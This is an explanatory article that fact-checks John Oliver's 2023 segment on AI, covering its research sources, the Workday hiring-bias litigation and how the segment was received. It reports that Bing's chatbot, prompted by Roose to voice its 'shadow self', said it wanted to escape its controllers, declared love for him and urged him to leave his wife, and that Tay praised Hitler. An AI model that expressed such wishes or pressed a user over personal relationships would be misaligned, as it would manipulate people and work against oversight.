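# John Oliver's 2023 Last Week Tonight segment on artificial intelligence

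## What the segment said in February 2023

*Last Week Tonight with John Oliver* is an American comedy-news programme that the cable channel HBO has shown on Sundays since 2014. On 26 February 2023, in the second episode of the tenth season, its host, the British comedian John Oliver, devoted the main story to artificial intelligence (AI), the building of computer systems that do work people associate with human thought. About 520,000 people in the United States watched the broadcast. The story, Last Week Tonight's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also went up on YouTube. MetaFilter's *Last Week Tonight with John Oliver* (2023), a discussion page for the episode, lists the video's length as 28 minutes.

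An episode usually opens with short items on the week's news (that night, the removal of James O'Keefe from the right-wing activist group Project Veritas) and then spends most of its time on one subject that the staff have researched. Oliver talks from a desk, plays clips from news reports and documentaries, and jokes about nearly every fact. He had covered related subjects before, in a main story on automation and jobs in March 2019 and a shorter segment in August 2022 on AI image generators, whose users had made pictures of him in a romance with a cabbage.

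### Three months after ChatGPT

The occasion for the segment was ChatGPT, a chatbot (a program that converses in text) that the company OpenAI had opened to the public in late November 2022. It runs on a language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of writing to predict which words should come next. A user types a request, called a prompt, and gets back an essay, a joke or a news script. ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion are examples of generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content in response to a prompt.

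The first seven minutes mostly show what people were doing with such tools. Oliver opened with a robot for training therapists, which complains that people stare at it on the bus and then announces that it is gay. A commenter on MetaFilter, married to the therapist in the clip, wrote that the clip came from a marketing video whose director improvised on the day. Several television reporters read out a passage and then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. One got a knock-knock joke from ChatGPT, with the punchline "ChatGPT careful, you might not know how it works", and Oliver replayed it at the end as a summary of his story. A YouTuber had ChatGPT write an Eminem rap about cats. School pupils had it do their homework, and 5% of Stanford students in an informal poll said they had handed in its text with few or no edits. Officials at Vanderbilt University had apologised for using it to draft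 a consoling email after a mass shooting at another university.

The business figures in the segment are sound, with some qualifications. The 100 million monthly users that Oliver gave for January 2023 were an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported that TikTok took about nine months from its global launch to reach that number, and Instagram two and a half years. Oliver also said that Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI. Neither company gave a figure when they announced the deal, which OpenAI (2023) described only as a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment". Bass (2023), in *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI*, attributed the $10 billion figure to an unnamed person familiar with the talks. Much of the investment was to be computing power. Google was also rushing to release a rival chatbot,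 Bard. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2023), promised on 6 February in *An important next step on our AI journey* that the public would get it within weeks.

The segment's eeriest example was a conversation that Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, had on 14 February with the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Oliver read out parts in which the chatbot wrote that it was tired of being controlled by the Bing team, wanted to be free and wanted "to be alive." Roose said in a clip that he had lost sleep over the conversation.

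Oliver left out the prompts that led to the lines he quoted. Roose (2023) published the full exchange along with his column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. He had brought up the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that a person represses. He suggested that the chatbot's shadow self, if it had one, might wish to change its rules, and he asked for an answer as unfiltered as possible. The lines Oliver quoted come after the words "If I have a shadow self". The chatbot was therefore producing the dark hypothetical wishes that Roose had asked for, which is much less strange than if it had produced them unprompted.

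Oliver said some people had already jumped to worrying about an "AI apocalypse" in which robots destroy everyone. Researchers discuss a more sober form of that worry as existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Oliver spent one sentence on the worry and did not argue against it. He said there were "other, more immediate dangers", as well as opportunities, that people needed to start talking about. The rest of the story is largely about present harms, meaning damage that AI systems already do or could soon do.

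### Narrow AI, general AI and an Atari game

Oliver's main explanation starts 6 minutes and 47 seconds in, according to km4s.ca's *The AI explainer you didn't know you wanted, but you need* (2023), a transcript that cuts many of the jokes. His first point was that AI is already everywhere. Phones use it to recognise faces, smart televisions use it to recommend programmes, and large companies use it to sift and rank résumés. The chief executive of the job site ZipRecruiter estimated that algorithms read at least three-quarters of all résumés for US jobs. He advised applicants to write for the software, because it determines whether a human sees their résumé.

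Oliver then distinguished between narrow and general AI. Narrow AI performs one task or a small set of related ones. General AI would show intelligent behaviour across a wide range of mental tasks, like the program Joaquin Phoenix's character falls in love with in the film *Her*. Oliver said that all the AI then in use was narrow. Some scientists thought general AI was unlikely for a decade or longer, and others doubted it would ever arrive.

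ChatGPT fits a little awkwardly in the narrow category, since Oliver had just shown it writing news copy, rap lyrics and school essays. He defined general AI by how many kinds of task a system can do, but then drew a lesson about consciousness, that a chatbot that writes that it wants to be alive is "just generating text" and is not self-aware ("Yet," he added). A system could be very versatile without being aware, so the claim about consciousness needs its own support.

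Narrow AI had become so good because of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data so that they learn patterns nobody programmed by hand. A neural network is a large web of simple arithmetic units, and training gradually adjusts the strength of the connections between them to improve the outputs. Oliver put it more briefly, saying that such programs get minimal instruction and massive amounts of data and then more or less "teach themselves".

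His example was Breakout, an Atari game in which the player slides a bat along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The narrator of the clip he played describes three stages. After 100 games, the program had learned to hit the ball and break bricks. After 300, it did so better than a human player. After 500, it had found the trick of digging a tunnel at the side of the wall and sending the ball behind the bricks, where it breaks many in one go. Giacaglia's *DeepMind*, an excerpt from a book on AI, describes slower progress, with the software still often missing the ball at 100 games and only reaching human level at 300.

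The program came from DeepMind, a London company that Google later bought, and Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain how it worked. The network received the last four frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each move that the game allowed, it put out one number, an estimate of how much score that move would bring in the long run. The program usually made the move with the highest number and sometimes a random one, so that it kept running into things it had not tried. Training then corrected the estimates. If $Q(s,a)$ is the estimate for making move $a$ at screen $s$, each correction pushed it towards

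$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the change in score, $s'$ is the screen that comes next, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later points count for less. The second term is the estimate for the best move available on the next screen. A move that scores nothing now but leads somewhere promising therefore earns a high estimate itself, which is how digging a tunnel can come out ahead long before the tunnel pays.

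This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward, combined with a deep network. It fits Oliver's definition loosely, because the program generated its own data by playing, ten million frames in all, rather than being given a large dataset. ChatGPT, which learned from text on the internet, would have fit the definition better.

Oliver joked that of course the program got good at Breakout, because it "did literally nothing else", like a thirteen-year-old with *Fortnite*. That is true of the one trained network, but it understates what the method could do. Mnih and colleagues ran the same design on seven Atari games and beat a human expert on three. Two years later, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported results for 49 games in *From Pixels to Actions*. On more than half of them, the program reached over 75% of a professional player's level. But Giacaglia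 records that it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where it helps to know what ladders and keys are for.

Oliver spoke highly of AI's benefits. Researchers had trained AI to detect early signs of Parkinson's disease from thousands of voice recordings, which he called "honestly amazing". Others had trained it to predict the shapes of proteins, normally very slow work, which could help scientists understand diseases and develop drugs faster.

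Oliver was more guarded about jobs. He said earlier automation had mainly affected blue-collar work, while this wave might reach people who process data, write or program, though he expected it to change some jobs and create others. An expert in one clip put lawyers at the top of the list and predicted that lawyers who work with AI would replace those who don't. Artists already had a grievance, because companies had trained image generators on billions of pictures from the internet, including artists' own work. The photo agency Getty Images was suing over it. When asked about plagiarism, Midjourney's chief executive said he didn't really want to be involved in that, but agreed that he might be when the interviewer suggested it.

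### The black box

About a quarter of an hour in, Oliver argued that properly addressing these concerns meant confronting some problems "baked into the way AI works". The main one is the black box problem, in which even a system's makers find it hard to say how it reached a particular output. He compared AI to a factory that makes Slim Jims, an American dried-meat snack. "We know what comes out, red and angry meat twigs," he said, and we know what goes in, but what happens in between is a bit of a mystery.

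The joke is a useful explanation because it correctly identifies the gap in understanding, but it misleads in one respect. A factory's walls hide its process, whereas the engineers who build a neural network can read every number inside it. But they lack a way to turn those numbers into reasons a person could follow.

Oliver returned to Roose's chatbot as evidence for this point. About an hour into their conversation, it had declared its love for Roose, and it later urged him to leave his wife. Roose said in a clip that he had asked Microsoft why, "and they didn't know either". Oliver jokingly explained that Roose has a job, listens and doesn't seem like a murderer. He said people who date men make the same calculation all the time, and "Bing just did it faster because it's a computer."

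Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why the chat had ended in a declaration of love, but suggested that its length and range had contributed. On 17 February, nine days before the broadcast, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions "can confuse" the model, and it capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft therefore had a fair idea of when its chatbot was likely to go wrong and a practical fix to try, but it could not explain what had happened in this conversation. That is a reasonable example of the black box problem, though a milder one than viewers of the clip would have thought.

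Chatbots also state false information as if it were fact, which the field calls hallucination. A reporter had asked one for an essay on Antoine De Machelet, a Belgian chemist and political philosopher who never existed, and got back a well-organised biography. Oliver called these programs "the George Santos of technology", after a New York congressman notorious for inventing much of his life story, and said they were "incredibly confident, incredibly dishonest". The comparison conveys that fluency is no sign of truth. "Dishonest" fits less well with what he had said a few minutes earlier, since a system that is just generating text has no truth in mind to conceal.

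Oliver said that finding out why a system went wrong often means reviewing the exact information its makers fed it. His examples were a skin-cancer detector that had learned to treat rulers in photographs as a sign of malignancy, and a self-driving Uber whose flaws became known only after it killed a pedestrian.

Oliver then turned to training-data bias, in which a system performs worse for some people or treats them unfairly because it learned from unrepresentative or prejudiced data. Joy Buolamwini, who researches this bias, had found that some of the largest and most influential datasets in the field consisted mostly of men and mostly of lighter-skinned people, which she calls "pale male data". Oliver cited pedestrian trackers that worked less well on darker skin, and hiring tools that learned from past prejudice, one of which favoured applicants named Jared who had played lacrosse in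 high school. He said that even when developers instruct a program to ignore race or gender, it can reach the same result in another way.

Oliver had the same worry about ChatGPT, because it had learned from the internet. In 2016 Microsoft had released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn how to behave from young people on Twitter, and in less than 24 hours it was praising Hitler. OpenAI had added filters to ChatGPT, with mixed results. When someone asked it what religion the first Jewish president of the United States would be, it replied that this was impossible to predict. A study had also found that filters against toxic speech can screen out writing by and about minorities. Oliver dismissed the complaint that chatbots were turning "woke", but it bothered him that their makers could not always control how they would respond to new guidance.

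Oliver said the trouble with AI at that moment was that it was "stupid, in ways we can't always predict", rather than that it was smart. Meanwhile, companies were using it to decide who gets a job interview and to steer cars. He then said experts feared that people would use chatbots and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to spread abuse and misinformation. That danger has little to do with stupidity, since a deepfake that fools everybody comes from a system that works well but is misused. These were only the problems people could foresee, and he pointed out that nobody at Facebook's launch had expected it to contribute to genocide.

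### What Oliver wanted done

Oliver spent roughly the last three minutes on remedies, beginning with explainability, which means that people can trace a system's outputs to understandable reasons. He said people should be able to find out "exactly how and why" a system reached any answer it gives. He thought companies would probably be reluctant to open their programs to scrutiny and might have to be forced. An attorney in a clip asked why anyone would trust companies to regulate themselves on AI when nobody trusts them to do so on pollution. The attorney thought that a lot of hiring software already broke the law, but that existing US law gave people no way to prove it.

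Oliver combined two demands here. A law can make a company hand over its data, code and test results, but not an explanation that its own engineers don't have. Oliver had used the Slim Jim factory to make the point that they don't have one. The attorney's complaint looks easier to address, because records of how a hiring tool scores different groups of applicants would show a good deal about whether it discriminates, even if nobody could explain how it works inside.

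As an example of what was possible, Oliver pointed to the European Union, which was then drafting its AI Act. The draft ranked uses of AI from high risk to low. His examples of high-risk systems were those that deal with employment or public services, or that put people's life and health at risk. Before going on the market, these systems would have to meet strict legal requirements on data quality, transparency, human oversight, robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. Oliver called this "a good start" on at least some of the problems he had discussed. The hedge was apt, because the uses he listed include résumé screening but have no obvious place for a chatbot that invents a Belgian chemist or courts a newspaper columnist.

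In his last serious point, Oliver said that AI had tremendous potential and, like any shiny new toy, would reflect the best and the worst of the people who use it. But if it turned out like most technological advances of the past few centuries, he said, then without care it could also harm the people who had least, "enrich the powerful" and widen the gap between them.

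## The studies and cases behind its examples

Most of the failures that Last Week Tonight described came from research and news reports published from 2016 to 2021. They involved image classifiers, a test car and hiring software. Oliver named few of his sources. The sources mostly support what he said, though some offer weaker evidence than the segment suggested.

### Rulers and skin cancer

The skin-cancer program came from Stanford University. Andre Esteva and colleagues presented it in a 2017 *Nature* paper, *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*. They trained a network on 129,450 clinical photographs covering 2,032 diseases, then compared its judgments with those of 21 dermatologists on biopsy-confirmed cases. It did about as well as the doctors. Oliver's figure of 130,000 images is right. He described them as pictures of diseased and healthy skin,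 but the tests involved the harder task of distinguishing cancers from benign growths, such as melanomas from ordinary moles.

A year later, Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) described the ruler problem in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a three-page article about the program. Three of the five authors had worked on the original. They wrote that the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because the malignant lesions in their data more often had one beside them. Oliver's line that "rulers are malignant" is close to their wording. But they mentioned the effect in passing and gave no figure for its size that would support his "way more likely."

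Researchers call this well-understood mechanism shortcut learning. A system picks up a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but has nothing to do with why the answer is right. To use invented numbers, suppose a hospital has 1,000 photographs of skin lesions.

| | Ruler | No ruler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Benign | 90 | 810 | 900 |

A ruler appears in 60% of the malignant pictures and 10% of the benign ones, so it is six times as common among the cancers. Training rewards anything that improves the predictions, and the ruler does. If rulers are otherwise unrelated to how a lesion looks, the best use of them on this data is

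$$\text{odds with a ruler} = \text{odds from the lesion's appearance} \times \frac{0.6}{0.1}$$

If a mole's appearance alone puts the odds of cancer at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, a ruler in the picture raises the odds to 6 to 4, or 60%. Without a ruler, the odds are multiplied by 0.4/0.9 and the probability falls to 10%, so the same mole gets the opposite verdict.

The shortcut makes the program more accurate on that hospital's archive, so testing it on more photographs from the same archive would not expose the shortcut. But at a clinic that puts a ruler in every picture, the ruler carries no information. The right answer for the mole remains 20%, but the program still gives 60%.

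Oliver could have supported his point about this kind of error much better with a 2019 study of ink marks by Julia Winkler and colleagues. They photographed 130 lesions with and without the purple marks that surgeons draw on skin, and ran both sets of photos through a skin-cancer program sold in Europe. The program correctly cleared 84% of the harmless moles without the marks, but only 46% with them.

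### "Pale male data"

The phrase is Joy Buolamwini's, and the research behind it is *Gender Shades* (2018), which she wrote with Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

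Buolamwini and Gebru also counted who was in two standard collections of face images. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one and 86% of the other. The first was three-quarters male, while the second had slightly more women than men, so only the first was both "pale" and "male". The error rates they found are now out of date, because the public audit got the companies to fix the specific problem it measured. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested the same three companies again, their errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points.

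The segment used none of these results about faces. It led into the phrase with a finding about self-driving cars. Viewers heard that pedestrian tracking "was less accurate on darker skinned individuals", and that Buolamwini blamed a lack of diversity in the training data. The MIT Media Lab (2023) correctly noted afterwards that the episode had highlighted work on bias by Buolamwini, a graduate of the lab. The Guardian's recap credited Buolamwini with the finding about cars, but that finding almost certainly comes from *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), a Georgia Tech paper that borrowed its scale for skin tone from *Gender Shades*.

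Wilson and colleagues tested eight publicly available detectors, programs that draw a box around each object in a picture, on street photographs from a driving dataset. They did not test any self-driving cars. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the detector's box and the correct box was a large enough fraction of the total area the two boxes covered. When the required overlap was 75%, average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9% for darker-skinned ones. When it was 50%, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%.

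The detectors found darker-skinned people about as often as lighter-skinned people, but drew less exact boxes around them. An inexact box could still mislead a car about where someone is standing. Viewers probably took the clip to mean that the detectors failed to see darker-skinned people, which would be a more serious safety problem.

The sample was also small. Only 100 of the 487 pedestrians in the test pictures had darker skin, and Wilson and colleagues calculated that any one detector's score for that group could be off by as much as 17 points. They put more trust in the pattern across detectors, since every one they tried scored higher on lighter-skinned pedestrians under the strict standard. At night the scores were higher for darker-skinned pedestrians, but that group included only 15 people.

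They tested Buolamwini's explanation indirectly. Their training pictures contained about three and a half times as many lighter-skinned pedestrians, so they retrained a detector to count mistakes on darker-skinned people more heavily. Scores rose for both groups, but the gap on the strict measure stayed at roughly four to six points. Unbalanced data may well still be part of the cause.

A newer paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), tested eight more recent detectors on four datasets and found balanced performance on lighter and darker skin overall. The detectors did markedly worse on children, and at night their performance differed between men and women. An early draft, titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, had reported a skin-tone gap of about 7.5 points. This reversal suggests that the skin-tone effect depends heavily on the choice of pictures and detectors. The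 finding about children now looks more important than the one about skin tone.

### The crash in Tempe

Oliver's deadliest example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A self-driving Uber test car with a safety operator at the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. Oliver's account follows, almost word for word, the report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents. The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

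According to the NTSB's timeline, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was ample time to stop. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber's engineers wanted to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. They had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking.

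The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, since she had been looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Oliver summarized all this as "among other issues". The larger problem is that he told the story as part of his discussion of the black box. Investigators reconstructed this failure to the tenth of a second, and its main technical causes were rules that people had written, so looking inside a neural network would have helped very little. Someone at Uber needed to consider what would happen when a person crossed in the wrong place.

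### Hiring software

The report that found hiring algorithms drifting towards bias "by default" was *Help Wanted* (2018), by Miranda Bogen and Aaron Rieke of Upturn, a non-profit group in Washington. They examined the tools that employers use at each stage of hiring, from placing adverts to setting salaries, and identified where prejudice could enter. Oliver's word "concluded" is accurate, but Bogen and Rieke reached their conclusion without measuring any product's results.

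Oliver's Amazon story comes from an October 2018 Reuters investigation by Jeffrey Dastin. Engineers had trained models on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. Amazon edited out those effects but could not be sure that others wouldn't appear, and it disbanded the team. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Oliver called the tool experimental and got the details right.

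The "Jared" example is less well sourced. Mark Girouard, an employment lawyer, told the anecdote to the news site Quartz in 2018. A client who was considering a résumé-screening tool had it checked and found that it treated the name Jared and high-school lacrosse as the best signs of a good employee. Neither the client nor the vendor is named in the story, and nobody has published the check. Oliver said that a company had discovered this about "its hiring algorithm", but according to Girouard, the client never used the tool. The anecdote is therefore partly encouraging, because the check caught the problem in time.

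The Jared and ruler examples involve the same mistake. If a firm's successful employees include several Jareds, the name helps to predict success in the firm's records, and nothing in training stops the model from using it. This also explains the workarounds Oliver mentioned, because deleting the column for sex does little if a women's college or a sport carries the same information.

### Can anyone prove it?

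The segment's boldest claim about hiring came from the attorney, who said that when the software breaks US law "you just can't prove it". A lawsuit filed the month the segment aired has become the main test of that claim.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose software handles job applications for thousands of organisations. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. Some rejections came within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday denies discriminating. It says its tools use only qualifications and its customers make the decisions. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares a résumé with a job advert and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low.

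Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let Mobley argue disparate impact, the legal theory that a seemingly neutral practice is unlawful, whatever the motive, if it harms a protected group more than others without good enough reason. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists what such a plaintiff has to show at the outset: a significant disparity, the specific practice responsible, and a causal link between the two. Good statistics on who got through and who didn't could be enough to show this, without anyone examining how the software works.

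Lin also ruled in 2024 that a software vendor could be liable as its customers' agent. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that a spreadsheet's maker is not responsible if an employer uses it to filter out everybody over 40, because the spreadsheet has no part in choosing, whereas Workday's tools allegedly do. In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she allowed a claim to proceed that the software screens out disabled people by using stand-ins for disability, such as gaps in their work history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

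The law therefore allows a challenge, but the statistics to support one have been hard to get. Workday has tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, and on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the company could keep the results secret. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain the ruling in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results for legal advice, so attorney-client privilege covered them. Mentioning the testing in a public fact sheet did not waive that privilege. Maatman and colleagues, who are lawyers for employers, recommend that other companies run their bias tests through counsel too. That is sound advice for a client, but it would keep the most useful evidence from anyone who sues.

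The same judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' records of applicants, because the customers own them. In July she held that Workday doesn't possess the records, although they are stored on its servers. The plaintiffs can still request them from the employers, as CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) points out, but some employers have told them to ask Workday. The plaintiffs won access to Workday's reports on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire.

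On 10 November 2026 Workday pointed to gaps in the evidence when it asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000 and refuse a wider class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that most of the 15,000 have no evidence that its AI ever scored them, and that the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it. It also says applicants described the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

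That last argument is weaker than it looks. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. Most applications are rejected anywhere, so rejections from both sets of employers are little evidence of whether the tools made rejection more likely for older people. Comparing rejection rates by age would be much more informative, but nobody has been able to do it.

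Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The age claim also raises the question of whether federal age law lets job applicants, not just employees, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have said it doesn't. In July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* docket, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question before the case ends. After almost four years, no court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

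Discrimination by software is easier to prove when it follows a fixed rule. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that rejected women aged 55 and over and men aged 60 and over. An applicant had discovered this by applying twice with different birth dates. The same test would not reveal a learned preference that shifts an applicant's odds by a few points. Federal agencies are also less likely to bring these subtler cases now, because President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to give disparate impact low priority.

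New York City passed a law intended to produce the missing statistics. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that rely on automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not have helped with Mobley's age claim. It also does not require employers to act on a poor ratio.

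Few employers have publicly shown that they comply. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool influences hiring enough to count, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or exempt. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, but only if someone finds the violations. The city's enforcement staff reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reported in December 2025 that they had found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. Mills reports that Connecticut has a simpler law, in force since October 2026, under which employers can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to the AI.

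The attorney was therefore right about the difficulty but, judging by *Mobley*, somewhat wrong about the reason. US law already forbids the conduct, and its main failing is that it doesn't get plaintiffs the records.

Employers increasingly use language models to read résumés. Outsiders can test these models without anybody's records by sending them thousands of résumés that are identical except for the name. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) did this with about 361,000 résumés and five models of the time. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, and Black men lower than everyone else. These differences changed the chance of being hired by a few percentage points at most. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) added realistic detail, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective. Models that had seemed fair then favoured Black applicants over white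 ones and women over men, by up to 12%.

These results fit Oliver's general warning better than his explanation. He expected software to repeat the prejudices of past hiring, and Amazon's did. The language models often show the opposite bias, and its size depends on the wording around the résumé. An employer would have trouble predicting the direction of the bias, and an audit of one set-up may not apply to another.

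### Filtered speech and scraped pictures

The study behind Oliver's example of speech filters was *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), by Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind. Oliver's sentence about "reduced coverage" of texts about marginalised groups, and of their dialects, comes nearly verbatim from the paper's summary. Welbl's team tried several ways of making a language model less offensive, including removing toxic text from its training data and blocking toxic output. All of these lowered toxicity scores on an automatic measure, but they also made the models worse at predicting text by and about minorities. Human raters often disagreed with the measure when it still scored the detoxified models' output as toxic.

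Albert Xu and colleagues (2021) found the same with another model, and traced it to a shortcut that toxicity filters learn. Words such as "gay" and features of African American English are disproportionately common in the comments labelled toxic in the filters' training data. The filters therefore learn to treat them as signs of abuse, much as the skin-cancer program treated rulers as signs of cancer.

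Neither team tested ChatGPT, which did not exist yet and which OpenAI trained partly on people's ratings of its answers, so Oliver's phrase "systems like ChatGPT's" goes beyond their evidence. A later study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) supported the worry in a different form. They gave language models, including GPT-4, statements in African American English and in standard English, and asked what job the speaker might have. The models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs, although they said mostly positive things when asked about Black people directly. Training on human ratings had reduced the models' open stereotypes without removing the hidden ones.

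Getty Images has so far mostly lost the case Oliver thought it might win. During the London trial in 2025, Getty dropped its main claim, which concerned the use of its photographs in training, because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. That November the High Court held that Stable Diffusion is not itself an infringing copy of the pictures, and Getty obtained permission to appeal that point. The court found only limited trademark infringement, over distorted Getty watermarks like the one Oliver had shown. Getty also moved its American suit from Delaware to California that year.

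## Reception in 2023 and the dispute over which AI risks come first

Press reaction to the segment was friendly and mostly brief. The Guardian ran a recap. The next day the San Francisco news site SFist praised Oliver for skewering "not-ready-for-prime-time products" and complained that ChatGPT had "dazzled gullible journalists". *John Oliver Nails It on AI*, a review of a few sentences in the engineering magazine Design News, credited the programme's staff with excellent research. Walters (2023), writing for the marketing agency Merkle in *"Last Week Tonight" Covered AI. Here's Our Take*, liked the point that people had been living with AI for years. Analytics India Magazine raised some technical objections.

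SFist treated the segment as a takedown and left out the Parkinson's and protein research, while Design News thought it covered both dangers and opportunities. Viewers on MetaFilter mostly discussed using ChatGPT for writing. A parent had used it to plan a Dungeons & Dragons adventure, and another commenter objected that it was "getting a free ride" from authors whose work it was trained on. Nobody in the thread mentioned biased hiring software, the black box problem or regulation. About a dozen comments are weak evidence, but they suggest that viewers remembered the first seven minutes better than the rest.

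Others used the segment to teach. The blog km4s.ca, which serves people who help immigrants settle in Canada, recommended it as a "fantastic introduction" and told readers who disliked Oliver's humour to start at the explanation. The blog's transcript, made with an AI tool, at one point renders "pale male data" as "mobile data". The programme more generally has some reputation as classroom material. *A Decade of The Last Week Tonight with John Oliver* (Pipaleshwar, 2025) quotes a fan who recommends showing it to pupils from middle school to college when a subject is hard to explain.

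No AI researcher, whether worried about present harms or about catastrophe, appears to have published a reply to the segment. The closest thing to a reply is the MIT Media Lab's short notice about Buolamwini's appearance.

### What a comic segment can do to opinion

No study of the AI segment seems to have appeared. The closest evidence is an experiment on a May 2014 *Last Week Tonight* story in which Oliver mocked television debates that give climate sceptics equal time. He staged a fairer debate, with three sceptics against 97 scientists, because 97% of the papers that take a position on the cause of global warming blame humans.

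In *A Statistically Representative Climate Change Debate*, Brewer and McKnight (2017) had students recruit 288 people online and randomly assigned them to watch either that clip or another from the programme, on net neutrality. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how sure they were that the planet is warming and that people are causing it, and also rated what most scientists think. Those who saw the climate clip averaged 5.97 for their own belief, against 5.64 for the others. The gap is 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), which researchers usually count as small. The clip had more effect on what people thought scientists believe, with averages of 6.21 and 5.63, a gap of 0.44 standard deviations.

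The smaller result depends on excluding some participants. Brewer and McKnight dropped 15 people from the climate group who could not correctly report Oliver's view, and those 15 also believed less in global warming. The other group had no such test, so its inattentive members stayed in. When the 15 are included, the difference in people's own belief is no longer statistically significant, though the difference in their view of scientists still is. The participants were also young, with a median age of 21, and they answered right after watching, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

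Among people with the least interest in the environment, the estimated score for what scientists believe was 5.87 with the clip and 4.48 without it. The clip made almost no difference among the most interested. A comedy programme can reach people with little interest in the subject because many viewers watch it for the jokes.

A University of Missouri experiment suggests the same. McKelvey's *Political humor can be deeply persuasive* reports that Molly Greenwood and colleagues showed students Oliver's clips on payday lenders and on the police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. They expected students to have firmer views about Ferguson, and Oliver did persuade them more about payday lending. Other students, who saw the same clips above Facebook comments disputing Oliver's argument, found him less convincing. McKelvey gives no sample or effect sizes, and the researchers acknowledged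 that opinion on Ferguson was less divided than they had expected.

The jokes themselves may help persuade viewers. In National Geographic's *To challenge misguided beliefs about science, try satire*, McKnight describes a test in which parents watched a *Daily Show* segment on vaccines with or without its jokes. Among parents with the strongest doubts, the version with jokes lowered reluctance to vaccinate by about 7%.

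In February 2023 most viewers probably had no settled opinion about AI, which should have made them easier to persuade. But the climate clip stressed one fact in four and a half minutes, whereas the AI segment made dozens of points in 28 minutes and gave no figure for how many experts agreed. A viewer could conclude that AI is biased, or amazing, or silly. Any effect was probably small and spread over several beliefs.

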